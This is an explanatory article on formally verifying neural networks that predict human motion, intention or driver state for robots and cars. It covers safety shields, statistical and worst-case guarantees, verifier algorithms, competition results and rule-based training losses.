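# Formal verification of neural-network models of human behaviour in robots

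## How robots predict people, and what a guarantee is

When a robot arm brings parts to a worker who assembles them at a shared bench, the gripper and the worker's hands keep passing through the same half metre of space. To avoid hitting the worker without stopping every time a hand moves, the arm must predict where the hands will be a fraction of a second later. In much recent research, a neural network makes that prediction. Such a network is a learned human model, which is a model fitted to data that predicts a person's motion, intention or state for a robot to use. Cars use similar models to predict where a pedestrian will walk or whether a driver is paying attention.

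Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a precise requirement in every case the model covers, or finding a case in which it does not. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* that aircraft control systems have had to meet such guarantees for years. Robots near people are harder to verify because the person is part of the system, and nobody has exact equations for human behaviour. Researchers have responded with different kinds of guarantees, including some about the neural network, some about the robot's motion, and some about how often things go wrong. Each guarantee depends on assumptions, and much of the work in this field is identifying them.

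### From the camera to the arm

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, built a working version of the bench. A camera records the worker 25 times a second. One network locates 13 body joints in each image and estimates how far off each location may be. Depth data from a second camera or a depth sensor turns these locations into 3D positions, which make up the worker's estimated pose. A second network uses the last 50 poses (two seconds) to predict the next 10 (0.4 seconds). The software then surrounds each predicted joint position with a prediction set, here a sphere that should contain the joint's true position with a stated probability.

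The spheres then go to a safety shield, a checker that lets the robot's planned motion run only if a safe stop remains available. At every control step, the shield takes the next small piece of the arm's planned motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a standstill. It computes the space the arm would sweep during this whole motion and the space the worker's body could occupy in that time. The arm carries out the step only if the two spaces do not overlap. Otherwise, it continues on the last motion that passed the check, which already ends in a stop. Since the arm starts at rest and every motion it begins includes a checked stop, it has a checked stop available at every step for as long as it runs.

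Suppose the worker drops a screw and lunges for it. Nothing in the previous two seconds indicated this, so the network predicts that the hand will stay over the parts, and the real hand leaves its sphere. This error alone is harmless, since the robot arm may be on the far side of the bench or moving away. It causes a collision only if the arm's approved motion passes through the hand's actual position before the arm can stop. The shield approved that motion because no sphere covered that position.

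Thumm and colleagues give the two events separate names. A prediction failure, F, occurs when some joint at some predicted moment lies outside its sphere. A dangerous failure, D, occurs when the arm touches the person although the shield had judged the motion safe. If every joint is inside its sphere, an empty overlap rules out contact, so D cannot happen without F, and

P(D) = P(F) × P(D | F).

The machinery safety standard ISO 13849-1 rates systems by how often they fail dangerously per hour, so a machine can be acceptable even if its predictor is wrong fairly often.

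Errors can also arise before the motion network runs. If the robot's own elbow hides the worker's wrist from the camera, the estimated pose may be wrong, and even a good predictor will then extrapolate from incorrect positions. The whole prediction also took a median of 66 milliseconds on a fast desktop machine, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 centimetres. Finally, the pipeline assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so the guarantee does not cover a colleague who leans in from the side.

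The opposite mistake, predicting a reach that never comes, makes the arm brake unnecessarily, which slows production rather than injuring someone. Avoiding such stops is the reason *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Busellato, Cunico and colleagues, 2025) gives for using prediction at all, since an arm that only reacts, or that always plans for the worst, brakes when it doesn't need to and stalls the task.

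Much of the research has not yet reached the stage where predictions guide a real robot. *PrediFlow* (2025) predicts a person's movement during shared disassembly work and accounts for how the robot's movement affects it, but its predictions do not yet influence the robot's plans. *Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) connects prediction to a motion planner for an industrial arm, but so far only in preliminary simulations. Until a predictor is used to control a real machine, researchers can measure little besides its accuracy, which is an unreliable guide to safety.

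### Three kinds of learned human model

**Body-motion predictors** are the kind used at the bench. They take a sequence of past joint positions in three dimensions and predict future ones. The usual score is the average distance between each predicted joint and its true position. *Multi-Resolution Haar Network* (2025) reports this score at intervals from 80 milliseconds to one second ahead. Thumm and colleagues collected results on Human3.6M, a standard set of motion recordings. Assuming that the person freezes in the last observed pose gives an average error of 88 millimetres at 0.4 seconds. The best published network in their comparison reduces this by about a third, to 57 millimetres. Their own network has an error of 69 millimetres, and they attribute the gap to using 13 joints where others use 22.

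A single predicted future doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. *CacheFlow* (2025) therefore estimates a probability distribution over future motions given the observed past, and a robot's software can sample many possible futures from it. Busellato and colleagues' network forecasts only the position of the centre of the operator's palm. It outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate at each future step, so the robot can keep a wider margin when the forecast is more uncertain.

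**Pedestrian trajectory predictors** represent a person as a point on the ground. In the standard test that *Intention Enhanced Diffusion Model for Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) follows, the input is 8 positions over 3.2 seconds and the output is 12 positions over the next 4.8 seconds. Researchers score the result by average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and true positions over the whole path, and final displacement error, the distance at the last point. The durations vary between studies. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) uses 1.6 seconds of observation and 2.4 seconds of prediction, and describes the 2.4 seconds as a modelling choice, not a reaction time or safety threshold.

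The network in *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) outputs a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The common protocol draws 20 samples from it and scores only the one closest to what the pedestrian actually did. This score can be misleading, because a predictor can do well with 19 bad samples and one good one, and a car approaching a crossing can't tell in advance which one is good.

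**Driver-state classifiers** output a category, such as "attentive" or "fatigued", whereas the other two kinds of model output positions. In *InCarEmo* (2026), a simple example, software finds points around the driver's eyes and computes the eye aspect ratio, essentially the height of the eye opening divided by its width, which drops as the lids close. A small classifier for fatigue takes as input the share of video frames in which this ratio is below a threshold, along with a similar measure of yawning. *Driver-Net* (2025) combines three camera views to assess whether a driver is ready to take back control of an automated car. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) notes that stress and mental workload may leave no distinctive visible trace. Some systems therefore add bodily measurements.

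*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) uses such a network. From eye movements, heart rate, hand sweating and data from the car, the network predicts whether the driver would respond to a request to take over, how long the driver would need, and how well the driver would then steer. A simple rule combines these predictions with the car's speed to label the driver attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The danger is that the car hands control to a driver who is not ready for it, rather than that the machine moves into the person, as at the bench.

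### Specifications, validity and safety

A specification is a precise statement of what a component or system must or must not do. At the bench, a specification for the predictor might read: at each of the next ten frames, every joint of the worker lies inside its predicted sphere. A specification for the whole robot has to mention the arm. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, require that at every moment *t*, for every robot link *i* and every body part *j*,

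either O_j(t) ∩ O_i(t) = ∅, or T_i(t) ≤ T_ij.

Here O_j(t) and O_i(t) are the regions that the body part and the link could occupy at time t, T_i(t) is the greatest kinetic energy the link could have at contact, and T_ij is the kinetic energy above which contact with that body part risks injury. In words, either the link cannot touch the body part, or any contact would be too gentle to injure.

The choice of specification matters as much as the proof. Busellato and colleagues require a minimum distance between a sphere around the operator's hand and a cylinder around the robot's last link and gripper. This is quick to compute and sensible for handing over parts, but a robot could satisfy it while its elbow struck the worker's head, because it covers neither the elbow nor the head. They acknowledge that fuller body models could replace these simple shapes. An arm with its power cut would also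 satisfy a requirement that covers only safety. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a car joining a motorway, where the safest policy is to wait until no other car is near. On a busy road, that means waiting almost indefinitely. Specifications therefore usually also include liveness properties, which require that something useful eventually happens.

The two bench specifications correspond to validity, which is whether the model describes people correctly, and safety, which is whether the robot avoids harming them. These are easy to confuse, but a robot can have either one without the other.

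In the driver-monitoring work, safety rests on the car's ability to stop rather than on the validity of the driver model. The network that Calinescu and colleagues rely on predicts the driver's willingness to take over with 96% accuracy, the time needed with 93%, and the quality of the steering with 83%. Being wrong about steering about one time in six would be alarming if lives depended on it, but they argue that these figures suffice because the car can always stop if the driver fails to respond. This seems right, though stopping in a motorway lane carries its own risk, which their analysis includes. For a robot arm at a bench, standing still is usually the safest option.

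In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) compared average displacement error with how well a self-driving car drove over 9,059 real-world scenarios, measured by collisions, jerkiness and travel time. The relation was weak, and lower error did not reliably bring better driving. Their explanation is that at a busy junction the planner must account for every plausible manoeuvre, and a predictor that is close on average may leave out one that the planner needs to account for.

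A result in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) seems to conflict with this. Replacing a driving model's wrong internal predictions about nearby vehicles with correct ones put its plans back on course and reduced collisions in the model's internal representations. The two findings are compatible because correcting a prediction at a dangerous moment can help a great deal, even if reducing the average error by a few centimetres over thousands of uneventful moments may not help.

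A model is also valid only for particular groups of people doing particular things. Much body-motion research relies on Human3.6M, which *Reverberation* (2025) describes as a dataset of 11 professional actors in 15 scenarios, such as smoking, taking photos and talking on the phone, with one person in each scene. These scenarios are quite different from assembly work beside a moving robot arm. *Graph-Based Recognition of Simulated Train-Driver States From Facial and Upper-Body Keypoints* (2026) reports 81% accuracy at telling alert, not-alert and emergency states apart, but the emergencies were acted, so the result does not show whether a real collapse at the controls looks like an acted one.

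### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

A worst-case guarantee holds for every case that the stated assumptions allow. The 2024 shield of Thumm and colleagues provides one without any learned prediction. It assumes that no part of the worker's body moves faster than 1.6 metres per second in any direction. After 0.4 seconds, a hand could then be anywhere within 64 centimetres of where it started, plus an allowance for measurement error. All the states a person could reach under this assumption form the reachable set. The proof covers every motion inside that set, including the lunge for the screw if it stays within the speed limit. The drawback is that the set is large. After 0.4 seconds, the ball of possible hand positions is more than a metre across and takes up most of a bench.

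A statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability for cases drawn in the same way as the data. The 2026 pipeline sets its spheres so that each joint at each predicted frame should fall inside with a probability of at least 99.99%, or P(p ∈ S) ≥ 1 − ε, where p is the joint's true position, S is the sphere and ε is 0.0001. This limits how often surprises such as the lunge should occur among people who move like those in the calibration recordings, but it doesn't rule them out. Allowing for these rare misses usually makes the spheres much smaller, so the arm can keep working closer to the worker.

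The worst-case guarantee is not necessarily better for containing no ε, since its assumptions can fail too and it gives no probability of that happening. When Thumm and colleagues tested their spheres against a worst-case model with a speed limit of 2 metres per second, they first removed all the test recordings in which somebody exceeded the limit. This made the comparison fair, since the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover such movements, but it also shows that people sometimes move faster than the model assumes.

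The general form of this reasoning is assume-guarantee reasoning. As Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe it, the verifier proves that a system behaves correctly on the assumption that its input satisfies a specification of its own. At the bench, the worker supplies the input. The 2024 shield's guarantee is thus a conditional whose first half is long:

- the sensors measure the worker's pose within a fixed error and a fixed delay;
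- no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second;
- the arm follows its planned path within a fixed error;
- the worker does not actively move into a hurtful contact;
- someone informs the system if an unusually large person is working beside it.

Any of these assumptions may be false at a given time. The proof is then still correct, but it no longer applies, and the arm may hit someone. Listing the assumptions is still useful because software can check some of them while the robot runs. For example, it can measure the speed of a hand, though it would have much more trouble detecting that a tired worker is about to lean on a moving arm.

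### Four routes to confidence

Kress-Gazit and colleagues sort the available methods into four, and order them from the most exhaustive to the least.

*Synthesis* generates a system automatically from its specification, so that the system is correct by construction. Calinescu and colleagues use it to choose when a car should warn its driver or slow down. Even with only three levels of attentiveness, two alerts and two speeds, there are 8^16 (about 281 trillion) possible controllers. A search algorithm generates candidates, and a program called a probabilistic model checker computes the risk, the nuisance to the driver and the progress of the journey for each. Although synthesis is the most automatic of the four methods, it still relies on an assumption about people. The results depend on how quickly drivers drift from one level of attention to another, which has to be estimated from data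 about drivers.

*Formal verification at design time* checks an existing design. It either proves that every possible behaviour of the system meets the specification or produces a counterexample, which the designers can use to fix the design. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to a robot that hands objects to a person, using a simplified, manually built model of the robot and the person.

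*Run-time monitoring* checks the specification during operation, without changing the design, so that the robot can shut down or switch to a safe mode when something goes wrong. It is the lightest of the formal methods, and it helps only if the warning comes early enough to act on. The safety shield at the bench spans two categories, because it computes reachable sets, a technique that Kress-Gazit and colleagues list under design-time verification, but recomputes them at every control step while the robot is running.

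*Testing* means running the system, in simulation or in the world, and observing what happens. It can handle the most complicated systems, but it proves nothing about the cases nobody tried. Busellato and colleagues had a second robot move a mock-up hand so that they could repeat the motion exactly. In the real trials of the 2026 pipeline, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it. This is encouraging, but the result would very probably have been the same if the arm failed once in a million movements.

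The more exhaustively a method examines a system, the simpler the description of that system has to be. Webster and colleagues used three methods that balance this trade-off differently. Their model checker explored every state of a model that left out most of the physics. Their simulator ran the robot's real code with a simulated co-worker, but only sampled what could happen. Their laboratory experiments involved real people, but cost and safety limited how many experiments they could run.

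According to both papers, no single method is enough. Webster and colleagues propose checking the methods against one another. If the proof and the experiment disagree, either the design is faulty or someone has described the robot, the person or the requirement wrongly. The engineers correct the mistake and try again until the results agree. In the handover task, the team found discrepancies this way and revised its models. Agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks if the same people built everything, because they can build the same mistaken belief about how workers reach for an object into both the formal model and the simulator. Only the experiments might then expose it.

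## Proving a property of a neural network, and training one to have it

A neural network that predicts a worker's movements can be described exactly by equations, unlike the worker. After training, its weights are fixed, and it computes its output from its input using multiplication, addition and a few simple functions. A proof can therefore cover the network's behaviour on infinitely many inputs, including ones nobody has recorded, without any knowledge of how people behave.

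### The verification query

Call the network N. A precondition P states which inputs x are of interest, and a postcondition Q describes the outputs that the requirement forbids. The verification query is then:

is there an x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold?

Q is the opposite of what the designers want, so they hope the answer is no. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) describes the two answers a verifier can give. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that such an x exists, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT means that none exists, so the requirement holds for every input that P allows. In one of the paper's examples, the output of a toy network with two inputs should always stay below 7. Q is then "the output is at least 7", and the answer is SAT because the input (0, 2) produces 22. In practice, a verifier may also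 run out of time and give no answer.

They studied a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot steered by a network with two layers of 16 units. The network takes in seven laser distance readings and the direction and distance of the target, and outputs a command to move forward, turn left or turn right. To check for head-on collisions, P covers readings with an obstacle straight ahead and at least one other direction free, and Q is the condition that the network outputs the command to move forward. The robot has no map and could meet obstacles in any arrangement, so P has to allow every possible combination of the other readings.

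A similar query for the bench might concern a network that predicts the position of the worker's wrist. P would confine the past wrist positions to the space around the bench, and Q would be true if the predicted position were further from the last one than a wrist could travel in the time. UNSAT would prove that the network never predicts an impossible jump from inputs that satisfy P. For a network that predicts how long a driver needs to take over, a reasonable requirement is that more time looking away from the road never shortens the predicted delay. No query of this form can test whether a prediction is correct, because that depends on what the person does next, which is neither an input nor an output of the network.

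### Intervals and branching

Most verified networks consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Its graph is a straight line in either state, so the only complication is the switch between them.

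Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 2, and two ReLUs:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 1), y = h1 − h2.

The requirement is that y is at most 1.5. The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each step through the network. h1 lies between 0 and 2. The input to h2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the upper bound is 2 − 0 = 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this method does not prove the requirement, although it is true.

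The bounds are loose because they are calculated as if h1 and h2 could vary independently. For y to equal 2, x would have to be 2 to make h1 equal 2, and also 1 or less to make h2 equal 0.

The remedy is to branch on whether h2 is active, which splits the range at x = 1. For x between 0 and 1, h2 is 0 and y = x, so y lies between 0 and 1. For x between 1 and 2, both units are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. So y lies between 0 and 1 over the whole range, and the requirement holds. The proof needs the formulas in x as well as the split, so that the two x's cancel. With plain intervals, the right-hand half has h1 between 1 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, which still allows y to reach 2.

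Modern verifiers often get the same result without splitting, by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The input to h2 is z = x − 1. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, and it never falls below αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. Since x is never negative, h1 is simply x, and so

y = x − h2 ≤ x − α(x − 1).

The right-hand side is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2 − α. Setting α = 0 gives a bound of 2, no better than the interval bound, while α = 1 gives a bound of 1, which proves the requirement. The upper line gives y ≥ x/2, so y is never negative either. Choosing good slopes for thousands of units at once is a large part of what the best verifiers do.

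### Why the problem is hard

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large family of problems that no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. One way to show this difficulty is to encode a known hard problem, 3-SAT, as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

If true is written as 1 and false as 0, then s = a + b + (1 − c) is the number of true parts in the clause "a or b or not c". ReLU(1 − s) is then 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. An output that starts at 1 and subtracts this quantity for every clause reaches 1 only if all the clauses hold. The inputs might also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for every variable. Each term is zero when the variable is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Some input therefore makes the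 first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

The construction needs one hidden unit for each clause and two for each variable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set whose networks have the same number of hidden units. The set's designer used formulas whose answers he already knew, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so that the set can expose verifiers that give wrong answers.

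For any one combination of active and inactive units, the network is linear. If P and Q are linear too, linear programming, a standard method, can quickly find a counterexample or rule one out. But the maximum number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. The Turtlebot network has 32 hidden units, so it has up to 2^32 combinations, about 4.3 billion. Kwiatkowska (2025) gives the same exponential growth for computing exactly which inputs lead to a given output, where the exponent is the number of units whose state P leaves undecided (*Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*).

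The number of undecided units is often much smaller than the number of units in the network. If P allows only a small range of inputs, most units stay on one side of the switch for all of them and never need a branch. The competition includes a tool called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing exactly the same function. This makes the same property harder to prove.

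### What the solvers do, and at what size

Marabou, a widely used verifier, uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic. It uses linear programming for the linear part of the network and delays choosing whether each ReLU is active or inactive for as long as it can. NeuralSAT, another SMT-style tool, also records combinations of choices found to be impossible, so that it does not try them again elsewhere in the search.

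Alpha-beta-CROWN works mainly by bounding: it encloses each unit between straight lines, as in the example, and improves their slopes by gradient methods, which is the "alpha" part. If the bounds are still too loose, it branches on undecided units and includes each choice in the next round of bounds, which is the "beta" part. It also adds linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations. It runs on graphics processors, which can handle many branches at once. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to an exact optimiser instead.

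The annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives the best picture of what these tools can handle. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and Marabou was not among them. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first again, with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. Its team had already won four years in a row by 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6 points.

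In the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, about 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. That figure flatters the field a little, since almost a third of the queries concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each. The range of networks in the competition is nevertheless wide:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
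| Stability check for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units unaffected. The allowed changes in the other image queries are also small, often one or two steps on a brightness scale of 255. The aircraft networks have only 300 hidden units each, but their queries cover large parts of the five-dimensional space of possible encounters. When researchers first posed those queries, some took days and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

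Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum and one from alpha-beta-CROWN. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Another entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds when it has searched hard for violations and found none, but has no proof. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". Many proofs also treat the network's numbers as exact, although computers round them, so the running network may break a requirement it was proved to satisfy if an input is very close to the limit. For a safety case, it would be sensible to run two independent verifiers and leave a margin in the requirement.

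### Why motion predictors are harder than aircraft advice

The bench network takes in 50 poses of 13 joints with three coordinates each, or 1,950 numbers. Image classifiers in the competition have more inputs, so the difficulty comes from the computations predictors perform on the data rather than from the amount of data itself.

Many neural-network models of human behaviour use attention, the mechanism behind transformers, in which the network calculates from its input how much weight to give each part of it. This involves multiplying uncertain quantities by each other, and straight lines enclose a product much less tightly than a ReLU. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had to shrink the competition's vision transformers to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of images correctly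 on a ten-class task.

Recurrent networks process a movement one frame at a time and feed each result into the next step, so any looseness in the bounds builds up. If each step widened an interval by an extra 10%, the interval would be more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps. Amir and colleagues met a related problem with properties that involve several decisions in a row, such as the robot turning left and right forever, because the query has to contain a copy of the network for each decision.

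Random sampling complicates verification because a predictor that draws 20 possible paths for a pedestrian doesn't have one output for each input. The usual solution is to treat the random numbers as additional inputs. The competition does this with a network that generates images of a car at a chosen distance, where four of the five inputs are random numbers confined to small ranges. But a Gaussian random number has no upper limit, so the verifier must restrict it to a finite range. Requiring a property to hold for every draw is also stricter than most designers want, since a predictor should occasionally produce an unlikely path. Diffusion models also have the problems of recurrence, because they refine random noise into a path over many passes through the network.

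The number of inputs grows with the number of people in view. Eight past ground positions take 16 numbers per pedestrian, or 160 for ten, and the network may compare every pedestrian with every other. A proof for ten people does not cover eleven. Certificates based on random sampling avoid many of these difficulties because they only require running the network, but their guarantee is statistical.

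Exact analysis is possible if the human model is small enough. Kwiatkowska describes a car approaching a pedestrian who may cross or return to the pavement. The car judges the pedestrian's intention with a neural network trained on video data, and the model of the scene contains only two successive positions, or four numbers. Her group's method works backwards through the network to divide the space of positions into regions, within each of which the network gives the same answer. It then computes a driving strategy that minimises the chance of a crash against a pedestrian who knows everything and is trying to cause one. The strategy therefore takes the network's mistakes into account. Few predictors in current use could be analysed this way.

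### Verified regions for a driver-state network

Driver-state classifiers are better suited to these tools because their inputs are often a short list of measurements and their output is one of a few labels. The University of York's SafeSCAD project, on cars that share control with a driver, applied Marabou to a network that predicts whether the driver's reaction will be slow, medium or fast. Grese and Pasareanu explain the method in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*.

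The analysis starts from a single recorded input x and measures how far the input can change before the predicted label changes. For a chosen distance δ, the precondition is that the new input lies within δ of x, and the forbidden output is any different label. An UNSAT result proves that the label is constant in that neighbourhood. Repeating the query with larger and smaller values of δ finds the largest distance for which this holds. A variant forbids only one particular label. Depending on how the car uses the prediction, the dangerous mistake may be labelling a slow driver "fast" or a fast driver "slow", and the query can forbid just that one. The region for the variant is at least as large as the first, because the variant allows every other change of label.

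Varying one measurement at a time shows which measurement the network is most sensitive to. Grese and Pasareanu also test increases and decreases separately, which can reveal a bias. For example, if a slight increase in some measurement changed the label but a large decrease did not, the designers would want to know why.

Neighbourhoods of single recordings are small, so the team grouped the data first. A clustering algorithm collects similar recordings with the same label. The verifier then works outward from the centre of each cluster to find a radius r such that every input closer to the centre than r provably gets the same label. Grese and Pasareanu call these balls "safe regions" and expect them to be larger than the neighbourhoods of individual recordings.

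They suggest two uses for the regions while the car is driving. The car could use them as guards, relying on a prediction only when the current measurements fall inside one. Alternatively, a safety controller could search the list of regions to judge how much to trust a prediction. Both are quick, since the car only has to compare the distance to each region's centre with a stored radius.

Whether this would help on the road depends on how often a real driver's measurements fall inside a region. The guidance gives no figures for the size of the regions, which could be very small relative to the space of possible inputs. With 20 measurements, halving a region's radius divides its volume by about a million. If most readings fell outside every region, the guard would nearly always report that it had no guarantee. The word "safe" is also stronger than the proof justifies. The proof shows that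 the network's label is constant inside the region, but the evidence that every driver there really does react quickly comes from the recordings near its centre.

### Putting counterexamples back into training

When a proof fails, the counterexample can become new training data. Grese and Pasareanu recommend this, and *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Liu, 2023) reports an experiment with a network that classifies a worker's intention, such as reaching or assembling, from the movement of the worker's hand.

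It is hard to know the right label for the new example. Suppose the verifier finds that a small change to a reaching movement makes the network classify it as "assembling". If the altered movement still looks like reaching, the network is wrong and should be trained on it with the label "reaching". But the change may have produced a real assembly movement, in which case the network is right and the old label is wrong. Changing one coordinate of a hand's path can alter what the movement means, whereas a picture of a panda still shows a panda after one pixel is changed.

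In Liu's method, a human expert decides which of the altered movements are genuine errors. After 5,000 rounds of training, the network was 92% accurate. Accuracy fell to 59% with a conventional method that added altered examples without this check, because many of the labels were wrong. Ordinary training ended at 82%, but it had peaked at 86% after 1,000 rounds before starting to overfit, so the fair comparison is with 86%. Liu's method takes up the expert's time, and running the verifier adds time to each round.

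### Turning a rule into a training signal

Another approach is to write down the rule and train the network on it directly. A project at the University of Edinburgh (2024), led by Jacques Fleuriot and Ram Ramamoorthy with Mark Chevallier as postdoctoral researcher, aims to do this for robots in homes and other places built for people. Its example rules are "never go past this threshold" and "avoid this region until it is clear".

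Rules of this sort concern the order of events and can be written in temporal logic, which adds words such as *always*, *eventually*, *next* and *until* to ordinary logic. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier and Whyte, 2022) uses a version for sequences that end, which suits a movement lasting a few seconds. The last step has no next step, so "next, the gripper is open" and "next, the gripper is not open" are both false there.

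Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly it performs. Chevallier and Whyte define a loss that is zero when a path obeys the rule and positive when the path breaks it. For the comparison a ≤ b, the loss is max(a − b, 0), the amount by which a exceeds b. For "this and that" it is the larger of the two losses, since both must be zero, and for "this or that" it is the smaller. *Always* takes the largest loss over all the steps. The loss for *until* is computed recursively, because "stay out of the region until it is clear" holds now if the region is clear now, or if the robot is outside now and the same rule holds from the next step on.

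Suppose a robot's hand must always stay at least 0.2 metres from a barrier, and the three positions on a predicted path are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 metres from it. The first two positions satisfy the rule and add nothing to the loss. The third is 0.1 metres too close, so the loss is 0.1. Training would then move the third position away from the barrier.

To know which way to push, the training program needs the derivative of the loss, and the ordinary maximum has a corner where no derivative exists. Chevallier and Whyte replace it with a smooth version,

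max_γ(a, b) = γ log(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ)),

which approaches the true maximum as γ shrinks to zero. Their main theorem says that the loss of a path tends to zero as γ tends to zero if and only if the path satisfies the rule. The limit matters. For a single step at a distance of 0.3 metres, which obeys the rule, the loss is about 0.03 when γ is 0.1, and less than a millionth when γ is 0.01. A small positive loss therefore doesn't show that the rule is broken.

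The team proved the theorem, and the correctness of their formula for the derivative, in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Isabelle then generated code in the language OCaml from the same definitions, so no programmer had to translate the mathematics by hand. The team connected this code to PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks. One gap remains between the proofs and the code, because the proofs concern real numbers and the code uses rounded ones.

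Taking this much trouble over a loss function makes sense because earlier hand-written code contained errors. The work builds on a system by Craig Innes and Ramamoorthy, in which a robot learns from demonstrations together with rules such as not tipping a cup until it is above the bowl. When Chevallier and Whyte compared that system's code with the paper describing it, they found that the code defined "not equal" differently and left out the loss for *until*. Such errors are easy to miss because the network still trains but learns a slightly different rule.

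In their experiments, they added the new loss to the ordinary training of a network that generates motion paths. They report that the network learned to follow a wide variety of rules, including avoiding obstacles and patrolling between places. The network produces movements for a robot and does not predict human behaviour, but the loss would work with any network that outputs a sequence over time. For a body-motion predictor, a rule might be that the distance between wrist and elbow stays constant.

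### Why a correct loss does not make an obedient network

Chevallier and Whyte's theorem shows that an individual path obeys the rule if its loss vanishes in the limit. The theorem does not cover the paths that the trained network will produce from other inputs.

Removing the second unit from the earlier two-unit network leaves a simpler one, y = ReLU(x). The rule is again that y is at most 1.5. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 0.5 and 1. Both networks output 0, 0.5 and 1 on these inputs, so both obey the rule, and any loss calculated from those outputs is the same for both. But at x = 2 the simpler network outputs 2, which breaks the rule. A verification query finds this violation because it covers the whole range from 0 to 2.

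Training may also fail on the examples it does see, because the rule competes with the data. Suppose a demonstration calls for an output of 2 where the rule allows at most 1.5, and the training program minimises

(y − 2)² + λ max(y − 1.5, 0),

where λ sets the importance of the rule. With λ = 0.5 the best output is 1.75, a compromise that breaks the rule. Only when λ is 1 or more does the best output obey it. Even then, the training of a large network may stop before it reaches the best output.

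Amir and colleagues found something similar in practice, although they trained their networks with rewards rather than logical rules. They kept the 780 networks that reached the target in at least 96% of training runs, and had no reason to prefer any of them based on success rate alone. The verifier found that some could still drive into an obstacle or turn back and forth for ever. When they tried such networks on the real robot, it behaved badly, as predicted.

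Some training methods narrow the gap by using the worst loss that interval bounds allow in a small neighbourhood around each training example, instead of the loss at the example itself. Networks trained this way are easier to verify, but they still have to be verified. The competition in 2026 included six image classifiers of this kind. One classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66% alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and would stay the same under small changes to the image. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, but the provable share was lower, at 60%, and one query in seven was still unresolved after 1,000 seconds.

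### Verifying only the last part of a robot's controller

The newest robot controllers rely on foundation models, very large networks trained on broad collections of text and images. No verifier can handle them whole. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, therefore divide the controller into two networks and verify only the smaller one. The large network condenses the camera image and the spoken or written instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small network takes that list, together with readings from simple safety sensors, and selects the action.

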